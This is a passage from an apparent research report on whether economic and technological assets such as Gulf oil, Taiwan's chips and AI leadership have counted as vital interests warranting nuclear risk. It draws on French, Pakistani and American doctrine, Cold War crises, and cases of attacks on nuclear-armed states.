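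The link with Iran is weaker. Iran had broken the international seals at its Natanz nuclear plant nine days before the speech. A French diplomat told the Arms Control Association that officials had prepared the text with that crisis in the background, but that Chirac was addressing new regional powers in general. Bruno Tertrais, a French nuclear strategist whom Parillo also quoted, pointed out that officials prepare such speeches months in advance.

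Later presidents did not repeat the example. In *Presentation of « Le Terrible » submarine in Cherbourg*, Sarkozy (2008) defined vital interests as the elements of France's identity and existence as a nation-state, together with the free exercise of its sovereignty. He mentioned competition for raw materials and energy as a risk facing France, not as a vital interest. In his speech *Discours sur la dissuasion nucléaire* (Présidence de la République, 2015), François Hollande returned to territory and population, which he called the heart of France's vital interests. He also asked who could believe that an attack on Europe's survival would have no consequences.

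Emmanuel Macron took the same approach in February 2020. He reaffirmed that French vital interests had a European dimension and, as the Polish research centre OSW (2026) notes, left their definition deliberately ambiguous. He also called for European control of maritime, energy and digital infrastructure. He treated this as a matter of sovereignty and industrial policy, and did not extend nuclear protection to the infrastructure.

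In his second speech, at Île Longue on 2 March 2026, Macron said that France had deliberately never stated its vital interests precisely (Macron, 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). He said they covered mainland and overseas territory and extended beyond the national borders. He did not mention supplies, and the only addition to the list was overseas territory. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*, describes this reference as new and connects it with Chinese threats to territories such as New Caledonia and with the dispute over Danish sovereignty in Greenland.

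The defence of allies, one of Chirac's two examples, was already an old theme in French policy. France's 1972 defence white paper described the country as living in a network of interests that extended beyond its borders. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) explains that French planners assumed a Soviet attack on West Germany, Belgium or the Netherlands could affect those interests, since it would soon threaten France itself. In 1995 France and Britain declared that they could not imagine a threat to the vital interests of one that would not also threaten those of the other. Sarkozy, Hollande and Macron all returned to this idea. In 2026 Macron added joint exercises with European partners and the possible deployment of French strategic air forces on their territory during a crisis.

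France gave strategic supplies far less emphasis than allies. No later president used the phrase when defining vital interests, and France has not built nuclear exercises or deployments around it. If repetition and preparation show what a government cares about, France was willing to take much more nuclear risk for allies than for oil. Geography probably explains much of the difference. An army that had conquered Belgium would be on the French border, whereas a hostile government in the Persian Gulf could do France great economic harm without threatening to occupy it.

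### Pakistan's "economic strangling"

The most explicit economic threshold comes from Pakistan. In early 2002, two Italian physicists, Paolo Cotta-Ramusino and Maurizio Martellini, published an account of their conversations with Pakistani officials. One was Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, head of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the country's nuclear weapons. Kidwai said that Pakistan aimed the weapons solely at India and that, if deterrence failed, it would use them in any of four situations:

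- India conquered a large part of Pakistan's territory
- India destroyed a large part of its land or air forces
- India set about the economic strangling of Pakistan
- India pushed the country into political destabilisation or large-scale internal subversion

The physicists gave a naval blockade and the stopping of the waters of the Indus as examples of economic strangling. Pakistan depends on the Indus and its tributaries for most of its irrigation, and most of its trade passes through a few ports. A lasting blockade or loss of water could therefore endanger the food supply and the state itself, in a way that the destruction of one industry would not. This fits the idea that an economic interest becomes worth nuclear risk when a country could not survive losing it.

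The threshold is still vague. Kidwai did not say how long a blockade would have to last, or how much water India would have to withhold. He was speaking to visiting researchers, and Pakistan has never published a formal doctrine that includes his four situations. Pakistan also had a strong reason to suggest that many different Indian moves might lead to nuclear war, because India has larger conventional forces and was massing them on the border in early 2002.

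Pakistan's concern about water has lasted, however. In April 2025, after India suspended its participation in the treaty that divides the Indus waters, Pakistan's National Security Committee declared that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert Pakistan's share as an act of war. It promised a response "across the complete spectrum of National Power". The committee did not mention nuclear weapons, but readers in both countries would almost certainly have seen that the phrase could include them. Pakistani officials have used their strongest language to warn India over water for more than two decades, which is better evidence of a vital interest than a phrase in one speech.

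### American lists: infrastructure and space

American governments have named economic and technological interests more often, though usually in the National Security Strategy, a general statement of foreign and defence policy that the president sends to Congress. The Clinton administration's strategies of 1998 and 1999 counted the economic well-being of American society and the protection of critical infrastructure among the country's vital interests. In the 1999 version, this infrastructure included energy, banking and finance, telecommunications, transport and water systems. The administration said it would do what it must to defend vital interests, using military force if necessary.

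In the same strategies, the Clinton administration also said that American nuclear forces should deter hostile leaders who had nuclear weapons from acting against vital interests. There is no sign that it meant to protect American banks with nuclear threats, although the two statements together could be read that way. Its programme for protecting infrastructure, which President Clinton ordered in May 1998, relied on cooperation between government agencies and the companies that owned the systems. The administration had used "vital" to mean both "very important" and "worth nuclear deterrence", and nobody reconciled the two meanings.

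In December 2017, the first Trump administration similarly declared unfettered access to space, and freedom to operate there, a vital interest. It said that harmful interference with critical parts of the American space architecture would meet "a deliberate response at a time, place, manner, and domain of our choosing". This is more threatening than the Clinton language because the administration specified an act and promised to respond to it. But the response could be anything from sanctions to an attack on a ground station, and the passage does not mention nuclear weapons.

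U.S. nuclear threats cover some satellites for another reason. In its 2018 posture review, published less than two months later, the same administration said that the "extreme circumstances" in which it might use nuclear weapons could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or warning systems. Satellites that detect missile launches belong to the last group, but a satellite that carries only television does not, even though the space declaration treated access to orbit as a single vital interest.

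American nuclear policy has come closest to covering economic assets with the word "infrastructure" in the 2018 review. After a draft leaked, *The New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was proposing nuclear retaliation for devastating cyberattacks, such as one on the power grid. Senior Pentagon officials denied that a cyberattack alone would bring a nuclear response. In the review, the administration paired infrastructure with the civilian population and required the attack to be both significant and strategic. It seems to have had in mind a non-nuclear attack that would do harm on the scale of a nuclear strike. On this reading, the deaths and the damage to the country's ability to function would matter far more than the price of the equipment.

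The Biden administration left these examples out in 2022. It still wanted to deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, and it described the bar for nuclear use as very high. The omission therefore narrowed the stated policy but did not rule out a nuclear response to an attack on infrastructure.

### AI in the 2025 strategy

The second Trump administration's National Security Strategy, published in November 2025, includes a short list of what the United States wants from the rest of the world. One item is ensuring that American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", "drive the world forward". The strategy describes all the items as the country's "core, vital national interests", its highest stated category.

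Judging by its other items, the list sets priorities for a whole foreign policy, and "vital" in it means very important. The items include a stable Western Hemisphere that sends fewer migrants, an end to economic damage by foreign actors, the freedom and security of Europe, and keeping any adversary from dominating the Middle East and its oil and gas, which recalls President Carter's 1980 declaration. No American government would run a serious risk of nuclear war over migration from Central America.

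Elsewhere in the strategy, the administration said it wanted the world's most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent, along with missile defences, to protect the American people, American assets overseas and American allies. It did not say which overseas assets it meant or connect them with AI. The 2018 posture review had named acts against infrastructure that might bring a nuclear response, but the administration named no such act against American technology.

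Nuclear threats could also do little to protect this interest. The United States would lose its leadership in standards if foreign governments and companies adopted Chinese models, chips or technical rules because they were cheaper or better. Washington could respond with research funding, export promotion or trade restrictions, but it could not plausibly threaten nuclear war against Brazil, for example, for choosing a Chinese supplier. A military attack on American computing hardware would be a different matter, but the passage does not discuss one.

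The posture reviews reserve nuclear weapons for the defence of "vital interests", and the strategy now lists technological leadership as one. Together, these statements make AI a nuclear interest only if the term means the same in both places. That seems unlikely, because by the same reasoning the Clinton administration would have threatened nuclear war over water systems and bank networks.

### Two commissions that ranked interests

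Two American commissions tried to use such words more carefully at around the same time, and they disagreed about technology.

The Commission on America's National Interests, a private group of former officials, senators and scholars, published reports in 1996 and 2000. Its members thought politicians called far too many things vital. They reserved the word for conditions strictly necessary for Americans to live safely and well in a free country, and found only five. Those on the 1996 list were preventing nuclear, biological and chemical attacks on the United States; preventing a hostile power from dominating Europe or Asia; keeping hostile major powers away from American borders and from control of the seas; preventing the collapse of the main global systems for trade, finance, energy and the environment; and ensuring the survival of allies.

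In both reports the commission ranked a lead in military and other strategic technologies, including information systems, one level lower, as an "extremely important" interest. Losing such an interest would severely prejudice, but not strictly imperil, the government's ability to keep Americans safe and prosperous. The commission said the United States should be ready to fight for a vital interest alone if it had to, but for an extremely important one only alongside allies whose own vital interests were in danger.

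The US Commission on National Security/21st Century, set up by the Defense Department and chaired by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, reached nearly the opposite result in April 2000. Its top category was survival interests, without which America would cease to exist as Americans knew it. These included safety from direct attack, the constitutional order, and the educational, industrial, scientific and technological strengths that supported the country's position in the world. The commission put the international energy, economic, communications and transport systems in its second category, critical interests, which it described as one causal step removed from survival.

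| Interest | America's National Interests | Hart-Rudman |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific and technological strength | Second level, as a lead in strategic technologies | Top level, as a core national strength |
| International trade, finance and energy systems | Top level | Second level |

The two commissions disagreed partly because they described the technological interest differently. A country can lose its lead in a technology and remain strong, as Britain did in many industries, but a country that lost its whole scientific and industrial base would be much weaker in everything else. Even so, experienced people on the two commissions considered the same country in the same year and ranked different economic interests highest, which supports the complaint that such rankings are subjective.

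Hart and Rudman's commission also saw technological strength as vulnerable mainly to American neglect. In its final report, in early 2001, it warned that only a weapon of mass destruction exploding in an American city would be more dangerous than mismanaging science, technology and education. Its main remedies were to double federal spending on research and to train more scientists and teachers. A commission can therefore consider an interest a matter of national survival even if it gives a president no reason to threaten another country. Nuclear weapons are relevant only if an opponent could destroy or take the thing in question and a threat might stop them.

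### Why governments keep the limit vague

A government that drew a precise line would tell its opponents how much they could safely do. If a state promised nuclear retaliation against any enemy that cut off half its electricity, an enemy could cut off 40% with some confidence. French officials have worried for decades about this tactic, which they call getting around deterrence from below. According to *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a June 2026 brochure from the French defence ministry, ambiguity about vital interests complicates an aggressor's calculations and limits its ability to use the tactic. The ministry's research institute also holds that the uncertainty should weigh on the aggressor, not the defender (IRSEM, 2020).

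A precise line also limits the choices of the government that draws it. If an opponent crosses it slightly, leaders must either start an unwanted nuclear war or show that their promise was false. Macron made a similar argument in 2026 when he refused to offer European partners a firm guarantee, saying it would be imprudent because it would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce opponents' uncertainty. Allied governments have no part in defining France's vital interests, although CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* points out that France now takes their interests into account in its calculations.

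Leaders may also be vague because they do not know where the limits of their vital interests lie. Chirac said that the president had to assess those limits continually, and Sarkozy said that vital interests could not remain static in a changing world. Such statements are convenient for a president, but they fit Schelling's point that no government can work out its response to every contingency in advance.

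If a state is vague about its vital interests, an opponent may guess wrong and attack something the state would defend. France therefore keeps the option of a single nuclear warning strike, which would tell an opponent that it had misjudged French interests and give it a last chance to stop. Allies may also find vagueness unconvincing. Fried, in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*, observes that Macron's 2026 speech gave Poland and the Baltic states no more tangible a guarantee than they had before.

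### Why a list is weak evidence

If governments blur the limit on purpose, reading their lists closely is unlikely to reveal it. A president risks almost nothing by adding an item, and if an attack never comes, nobody will find out whether the president meant it. Conditional wording lowers that risk further, since Chirac's successors could have let an attack on French supplies go unanswered without breaking any promise he had made.

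Statements about vital interests are often aimed at a domestic audience. The Elcano Royal Institute suggested that Chirac may have been trying to protect the nuclear budget before he left office, at a time when France had no obvious enemy to justify it. He told his listeners that nuclear forces took less than 10% of defence spending and that it would be irresponsible to question this. A government that wants money for nuclear forces has reason to name more things they might protect. Similarly, a government may call semiconductors vital because it wants money for semiconductor factories.

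Omissions are almost as hard to interpret. Chirac presented supplies as one example "among others", so his successors did not necessarily change French policy by choosing different examples. Emmanuelle Maitre, of the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris, told a parliamentary hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 43* (2026) that all the presidents had insisted on vital interests while deliberately leaving them somewhat ambiguous. She noted that Hollande's 2015 speech had been more specific than others. When Macron did not repeat Hollande's sentence about protecting the French population, nobody concluded in 2026 that he had stopped protecting it.

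Promises of restraint have the same weakness. China could quickly abandon its no-first-use policy, and opponents cannot verify whether its leaders would keep to it if they were about to lose a war over Taiwan. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said in August 2019 that India had strictly kept to no first use but that its future policy would depend on circumstances.

Lists of vital interests are more informative when a government names a particular act, repeats the threat over many years and prepares its forces to carry it out. The defence of European allies meets all three conditions for the United States, and perhaps two for France. Pakistan's economic strangulation threshold meets the first two in part. Chirac's strategic supplies and the American declaration on AI meet none so far, although a president could change that quickly after a serious attack.

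## Crises and war plans: when economic assets carried nuclear risk

Declassified records of crises and war plans are better evidence of what governments value than declaratory policy is. Officials arguing in secret have less reason to exaggerate than presidents making speeches, and officers writing a war plan have to decide what they would destroy and with which weapons. American and British records show that officials discussed nuclear weapons in connection with Persian Gulf oil, but that the United States ran greater nuclear risks over places with almost no economic worth.

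### Kennan's centres of industrial power

The American diplomat George Kennan, who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, made the best-known economic argument for protecting other countries. He thought that five centres decided the world balance of power, and that only these five could produce modern armaments in quantity. Dickinson College's *Containment Doctrine* lists them as the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. If the Soviet Union added German and Japanese industry to its own, it might eventually outproduce the United States.

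After Kennan took charge of the State Department's planning staff in 1947, his attention shifted from the Soviet threat to American interests, according to the United States Institute of Peace. He wanted to rebuild Western Europe, western Germany and Japan so that the Kremlin could not gain a preponderance of power in Eurasia. American policy broadly followed this plan. The United States paid for part of Western Europe's recovery from 1948, joined NATO in 1949 and signed a security treaty with Japan in 1951.

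Kennan's argument does not explain why American protection became nuclear. He thought the Soviet threat was political and expected to meet it mainly with economic aid. In a 1950 memorandum quoted in a VQR essay, he urged Secretary of State Dean Acheson to treat nuclear weapons as "superfluous to our basic military posture" and to hold them only in case an opponent used its own. Other officials wanted nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger army in Europe, a region they had already decided to defend.

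American commitments also soon went beyond Kennan's list. Iceland and Portugal were founding members of NATO, and in June 1950 President Truman sent troops to South Korea, which had little industry. Industrial power helps explain why West Germany and Japan became such important allies, but both countries also had tens of millions of people and had hosted American garrisons since 1945, so we can't tell how much nuclear risk the United States would have run for their factories alone.

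### The plans to wreck the oilfields

The Persian Gulf was not one of Kennan's centres, because it produced fuel rather than weapons. In 1948 American officials concluded that they could not expect to hold Middle Eastern oil against a determined Soviet attack, so they planned to wreck the oilfields. The National Security Council warned in NSC 26 that Soviet forces could use the oil for military operations if the Allies left the installations intact. Destroying the refineries, storage tanks and loading equipment would prevent that, even if the wells stayed open. But an enemy retreating later might set fire to open wells and drain the reserves, which was a reason to plug them too.

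The plan became government policy on 10 January 1949, according to the National Security Council's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953). The Council wanted demolition only as a last resort, before an enemy occupied the Saudi fields, and called for secret talks with Britain about doing the same elsewhere. American and British oil companies were to do much of the work, according to History News Network's *U.S., Britain Developed Plans to Disable or Destroy Middle Eastern Oil Facilities*. The CIA secretly imported explosives. The National Interest's *America and Britain Once Planned to Nuke the Middle East’s Oil Fields* gives the American aim as keeping Saudi oil from the Soviet Union for up to a year. By December 1953 officials were also thinking about the oil's future, and titled their new draft policy *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War* (1953).

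Some of the methods they considered were nuclear or radiological. The United States briefly thought about scattering radioactive pellets over the oilfields to make them uninhabitable without destroying them. The National Security Archive's *Britain Considered Nuking Middle East Oil Fields if USSR Invaded, Documents Show* (2016) describes British officers who considered using nuclear weapons if they lacked suitable conventional ones. A version of the denial plans lasted at least until the Kennedy administration.

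The plans assumed that Soviet forces had already invaded, and the nuclear weapons would have served as demolition charges. None of this shows that either government would have started a nuclear war to keep the oil. The planners were willing to destroy oil that their own countries needed because they feared what the Soviet Union would do with it, and in 1949 they cared more about denying it to a rival than about owning it.

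### The Carter Doctrine and the Pentagon study

By the late 1970s the industrial democracies depended much more heavily on Gulf oil. *Capabilities for Limited Contingencies in the Persian Gulf*, a secret Pentagon study (Davis, Davies and colleagues, 1979), projected that in 1985 the Gulf would supply 29% of the oil used by the United States and Canada, 53% of Western Europe's and 68% of Japan's.

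They considered some threats to this oil more serious than others. They thought a temporary or partial interruption might not affect vital interests at all, and that armed force might be unable to prevent one. To guard against bombing and sabotage, they recommended larger petroleum stocks, stronger installations and a reserve of spare equipment. They expected American minesweeping helicopters to reopen the Strait of Hormuz in two to four weeks if Soviet forces mined it by surprise.

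Soviet control of the oil worried them far more, because Moscow could then put pressure on every government that needed it. Davis and his colleagues thought this might break up NATO without a war. Planners believed they could still fuel NATO forces after almost any cut-off, because those forces would need only about 2.2 million barrels a day in wartime, out of a total demand in the industrial democracies of about 53 million.

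They raised the possibility of nuclear use only for a Soviet invasion of Iran, which they considered improbable. Soviet ground forces already in the region would have outnumbered those of the American contingency force by roughly five to one. The United States might have to "threaten or make use of tactical nuclear weapons" to prevail. Most of their recommendations for Iran were conventional, such as training troops for mountain warfare and moving them there faster.

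The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. On 23 January 1980, Carter declared that the United States would repel any attempt by an "outside force" to gain control of the Gulf region "by any means necessary, including military force". Hunter, who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff, points out that "outside force" did not mean Iran or Iraq. Carter had therefore promised to keep the Gulf out of Soviet hands, which is narrower than promising to keep the oil flowing. The promise did not apply when Iraq invaded Iran that September, although both countries were major oil exporters.

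Carter made this promise a week after three members of the same staff warned his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, about Iran. According to a State Department footnote summarising their memorandum, they thought the United States could not stop a Soviet invasion without nuclear weapons, and that its best response would be to occupy the southern oilfields, or to occupy southern Iran together with Iraq. In February, Welch's *Soviet Union Moves into Iran* added that American troops would also have to enter Saudi Arabia. He and his colleagues disagreed about bombing the advancing Soviet forces, partly because the United States would then be starting the fighting.

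*U.S. Should Consider Nuclear Weapons in Iran, Secret Report Says* (Burt, 1980), a *New York Times* story, made the Pentagon study public at the beginning of February. Senators were already pressing Defense Secretary Harold Brown on whether the United States could defend the oil. Henry Jackson, a Democrat, asked him whether it was wise to announce a doctrine the country might not be able to uphold. The leaked study raised nuclear weapons as one possible means of defense, and Soviet officials could read the story too.

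### The argument of September 1980

That summer Soviet forces held a large exercise near Iran, and the administration had to decide how far to carry out Carter's promise. Brown admitted on 22 August that the United States could not defend Iran but might save the Saudi oil, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. In 30 days the United States could move one and one-third divisions to Iran, where they would face 16 to 20 Soviet divisions. On 2 September Brzezinski suggested spreading any war to other regions by closing the Baltic and Black Seas or blockading Soviet ports. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie said this sounded like World War III, according to *SCC Meeting of 29 Aug 1980*, a misdated memorandum by the CIA officer Ames.

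Three days later they argued about what the oil was worth. According to the State Department's summary, Muskie predicted that Congress would ask whether 11% of America's oil was worth a nuclear war. Brown asked whether anyone believed that the United States would lose only 11% of its oil if it did nothing. Muskie replied that even if Europe fell as a result, Americans might accept that rather than risk nuclear war. He agreed with Brzezinski that losing the Gulf would lead to losing Europe, but insisted that NATO was different because the United States had forces there. Brown and Brzezinski had already cited Berlin, where the United States could not have defended itself but had left no doubt that it would respond.

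For Muskie, V in the critical-risk formula was a modest share of the oil supply, while for Brown it was the whole Western alliance. Nobody at the meeting argued that the oil was worth a nuclear war for economic reasons alone.

They compromised on a warning that a Soviet attempt to seize the Gulf "could lead" to a direct military confrontation, and Muskie read it to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 25 September. Acton and Grajewski (2024), in *The Forgotten World War III Scare of 1980*, found that the draft Carter approved also mentioned "incalculable consequences", a phrase the American government had used before to convey nuclear threats. In December, after losing the presidential election, Carter told the National Security Council that the United States could not defend Iran without using nuclear weapons.

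This makes Gulf oil the strongest case we know of an economic asset that carried nuclear risk. But Acton and Grajewski also found that the Soviet Union had planned no attack. It held the exercise because it feared American forces would enter Iran, and its leaders worried that Washington wanted direct military control of the oil. The absence of a Soviet attack is therefore not evidence that the threat worked, and Carter never had to decide whether to carry it out. The Europeans, who needed the oil more than the Americans did, were not convinced that losing the Gulf would put them under Soviet control.

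American planners did not want to depend on nuclear threats in the Gulf for long. One official argued, in a paper the State Department has since published, that nuclear parity with the Soviet Union forced the United States to rely more on conventional forces, and that the Gulf added a whole new requirement for them. The military command that Carter created for the region later became US Central Command. Still, MERIP's *On the Beach* (1983) describes senior Reagan administration officials who explicitly linked nuclear strategy with the ability to intervene in the Middle East.

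### Suez

Britain and France had already fought over an oil route in 1956. That July, President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, which carried about two-thirds of Western Europe's oil. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, compared this to a thumb on Britain's windpipe. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret agreement with Britain and France, whose aircraft began bombing on 31 October and whose paratroops landed on 5 November. That evening the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eden asking how Britain would feel if a stronger country attacked it with rockets. Britain accepted a ceasefire the next day, and France reluctantly followed.

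Britain had atomic bombs by then, but there is no good evidence that Eden thought of threatening to use them. The Soviet threat does not seem to have decided the matter either. Moscow probably had no missile that could reach London from Soviet territory, and most historians think American pressure mattered more. Investors were selling the pound, and President Eisenhower's administration would neither support it nor replace the lost oil until Britain agreed to withdraw. Eisenhower was ready to retaliate if the Soviet Union attacked Britain or France themselves, but he would not run a nuclear risk over the canal.

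The canal was also less vital than Eden had supposed. Egypt blocked it with sunken ships, and it stayed closed until the following spring. Britain managed with petrol rationing, American oil and tankers that went around Africa. After the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the canal was shut for eight years, and Western European economies grew for most of that time.

Suez is an imperfect test, because Egypt had no nuclear weapons and the decisive pressure came from an ally. Still, as the pressure grew, Britain and France gave up an asset they had called indispensable, though the consequences they faced were far less severe than nuclear war. France sped up its atomic bomb programme afterwards, but the closest a French president has come to extending nuclear deterrence to an oil route is Chirac's conditional remark about strategic supplies, fifty years later.

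### Berlin, Quemoy and Matsu

West Berlin had about 2.2 million people in 1961 and depended on West German subsidies. Its economic value to the United States was negligible, but American planning for its defence went further towards nuclear war than any planning for the Gulf in the open record. In October 1961 Kennedy approved a sequence of responses to a Soviet blockade, starting with diplomacy and small military probes. If everything else failed, the United States would launch a few nuclear strikes to demonstrate its will, then use nuclear weapons tactically, and finally wage general nuclear war. A month earlier Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, had outlined a surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces.

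Kennedy did not think the city alone justified this. His aide Kenneth O'Donnell later recalled him saying that it seemed stupid to risk a million American lives over access rights on an autobahn, and that the freedom of all Western Europe would have to be at stake first. Berlin mattered partly because its loss might shake West Germany, whose industry was on Kennan's list.

The communist side had a more direct economic interest. Roughly three million people had left East Germany since 1949, many of them young and skilled, and by 1961 most were leaving through Berlin. Khrushchev had threatened the Western position in the city for nearly three years, but he used the Wall to stop the loss of workers without challenging the Western garrisons.

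Quemoy and Matsu, the small islands that Chiang Kai-shek held beside the Chinese mainland, had fishing villages, farms and many soldiers. Communist artillery began shelling Quemoy in September 1954. During that crisis, in March 1955, Eisenhower told reporters he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". The shelling resumed in August 1958. Morton Halperin, then at RAND, wrote a classified history of the 1958 crisis, which Ellsberg made public. It records that General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to begin with small nuclear weapons on Chinese airfields if China tried to take the islands. If that failed, he saw no alternative to nuclear strikes as far north as Shanghai. He expected nuclear retaliation against Taiwan, and possibly against the American bases on Okinawa, and thought the United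 States would have to accept this if it meant to defend the islands.

Eisenhower refused to authorise nuclear use in advance and wanted any fighting to begin with conventional weapons. In October China cut the shelling back to alternate days. Even so, the president had accepted a visible chance of nuclear war over islands he did not consider militarily important.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles explained why in a memorandum that Eisenhower approved in September 1958. He argued that if Quemoy fell, Chiang's government on Taiwan might fall too, American positions across the western Pacific could become untenable, and Japan, with its great industrial potential, would probably drift into the communist orbit. Every step in this forecast was doubtful, but it ended with the loss of one of Kennan's five centres. Dulles was defending Quemoy, which had no economic value, partly to keep Japan's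 industrial potential out of communist hands.

Troops already in place probably mattered as much as this reasoning. The United States had a garrison in Berlin, and Chiang had put about a third of his army on the offshore islands. The United States had no forces to defend in Iran, which was Muskie's reason for treating Iran differently from NATO.

### A technological lead guarded by trade rules

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies also tried to protect their lead in technology. From about 1950 they worked through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, an informal group that met in Paris and had no treaty. Its members agreed to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc and kept shared lists of what to control, including arms, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Each government enforced the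 lists under its own laws, and none threatened military action, let alone nuclear war, to protect the lead.

In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke export rules by supplying Soviet shipbuilders with computer-controlled equipment for making propellers. American officials believed the equipment helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find, although Moscow had also learned from its spies how easily the US Navy could hear them. Few civilian technologies affect the nuclear balance so directly. When the sale became public in 1987, Japan prosecuted company employees and tightened its export law, and Congress imposed trade sanctions on both companies.

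A nuclear threat would have been useless here because technology leaked through individual sales and thefts, often from companies in allied countries, and no single loss was large enough to fight over. When the Soviet Union could not buy technology, it set up front companies, stole designs and copied IBM's computers rather than threaten war. It could be patient because the Western lead in computing never seemed likely to disarm it.

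Governments came closer to a preventive attack when the technology was a nuclear weapons programme. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, but decided against an unprovoked strike. In August 1969, during fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, so an attack would have carried a real risk of nuclear war. The Soviet Union may only have been trying to frighten China into negotiating, and it did not attack. In both cases the sites had almost no commercial value, and China's rivals feared the weapons they would produce.

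### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan is the best current test of whether a technological asset can make territory worth nuclear risk. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that train and run the leading AI models. President Tsai Ing-wen called the industry a "silicon shield" in 2021. In 2023 Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, told senators that a halt in TSMC's production could cost the world economy between $600 billion and more than $1 trillion a year. That same year Vivek Ramaswamy, then seeking the Republican presidential nomination, said the United States should defend Taiwan until American chip production could meet US needs, and that the US commitment should change after that.

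Others doubt that the chips would be decisive. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued in 2022 that nobody could take the company by force, because an invasion would cut off the constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, software and equipment that its factories need to operate. If Liu was right, China could not gain the industry by conquest, and the United States might not save it even if it won the war. Brendan Green and Caitlin Talmadge argued in *Then What?* (2022) that Taiwan's military value lies in its position, from which Chinese submarines and underwater sensors could threaten American forces in the Philippine Sea.

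Some Americans have applied the logic of the 1949 oil plans to Taiwan's chip factories. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories if China invaded. In 2023 Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, responded to similar American remarks by saying that his forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the island's facilities.

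In its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), the second Trump administration said that Taiwan deserved attention partly for its dominance of semiconductor production, "but mostly" because it separates Northeast from Southeast Asia and offers access to the Second Island Chain, the line of Pacific islands that runs from Japan through Guam. Taiwan's location also had economic importance, since the administration noted that a third of world shipping passes through the South China Sea each year. The administration called deterring a war over Taiwan a priority and hoped to do so through conventional military superiority, but did not mention nuclear weapons in that passage.

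We think the administration put the two in the right order. The United States considered nuclear strikes in the Taiwan Strait in 1958, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, and China's claim to the island also predates the industry. The chips may still raise the stakes for both governments. But the island's location is fixed, while the chips' contribution could shrink as TSMC and its competitors build more factories elsewhere.

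Something similar has happened with oil. In the same strategy, the administration expected the Middle East to matter less as American energy production grew, but still wanted to keep Gulf energy out of the hands of "an outright enemy".

### Control by a rival, and the limits of the evidence

When officials linked an economic asset with nuclear weapons, they were usually worried about what a rival could do with it. When they expected only economic losses, they turned to stockpiles, rationing, new suppliers or trade sanctions. Economic assets therefore mattered mainly as a means to power, though not always narrowly military power. Davis and his colleagues, for example, expected NATO to have enough fuel to fight but feared that it would lose the political unity to do so.

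An asset should therefore carry the most nuclear risk when a rival could capture it in working order. Soviet engineers could have pumped Saudi oil within a year or so even after a thorough demolition, but Chinese engineers might never get a captured TSMC factory to run without foreign help. A rival gains no new power from an asset it can only destroy, although destroying it may still weaken the owner.

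This pattern depends on a few contested cases. Brown and Brzezinski wanted a strong commitment to the Gulf, and their colleagues were least willing to abandon Europe, so both men had reason to link the Gulf to Europe whether or not they were sure of the link. Dulles had a similar reason to bring in Japan. The records are also incomplete and mostly American. All three options in Brzezinski's February 1980 memorandum to Carter, *Our Options if the Soviets Intervene in Iran*, are still classified. Nuclear historians rarely study disputes over trade or resources in which nobody thought of nuclear weapons, and including them would make the link between economic assets and nuclear risk look even weaker.

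The effect of having troops in Berlin and on the offshore islands is harder to account for. If several American divisions had been guarding the Iranian oilfields in 1980, Muskie might have lost the argument, and it would have been hard to tell whether the United States had taken the risk for the oil or for the soldiers.

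## Attacks on nuclear-armed states: which losses drew no nuclear reply

Since 1973, nuclear-armed states have lost territory, warships, bombers, oil refineries and chip factories to enemy attack, and none has replied with a nuclear weapon. These cases are good evidence that the bar for nuclear use is high, because the governments were responding to real losses, while officials writing war plans could only guess how their governments would react.

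Attacks that drew no nuclear reply are weaker evidence about vital interests, because a state can accept a chance of nuclear war without using a nuclear weapon. Most of the states attacked had little opportunity to show whether they would accept that chance. Britain, for example, ran almost no nuclear risk by sending a fleet to retake the Falkland Islands, since Argentina had no nuclear weapons. The most useful cases are those where the victim could have hit back at another nuclear-armed state.

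| Attack | Losses | Nuclear signals | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Syria on Israeli-held land, 1973 | More than 2,500 soldiers | Israel probably readied some missiles | Conventional counter-offensive |
| Argentina on the Falklands, 1982 | The islands for ten weeks, 255 servicemen, six ships | Britain ruled out nuclear use | Conventional reconquest |
| Pakistan on Indian posts at Kargil, 1999 | Mountain posts for about two months, 527 soldiers | A Pakistani official hinted at nuclear use | Ground and air attacks on India's side of the line |
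| Ukraine on Russian warning radars, May 2024 | Damage to at least one radar | None specific to the attack | None specific to the attack |
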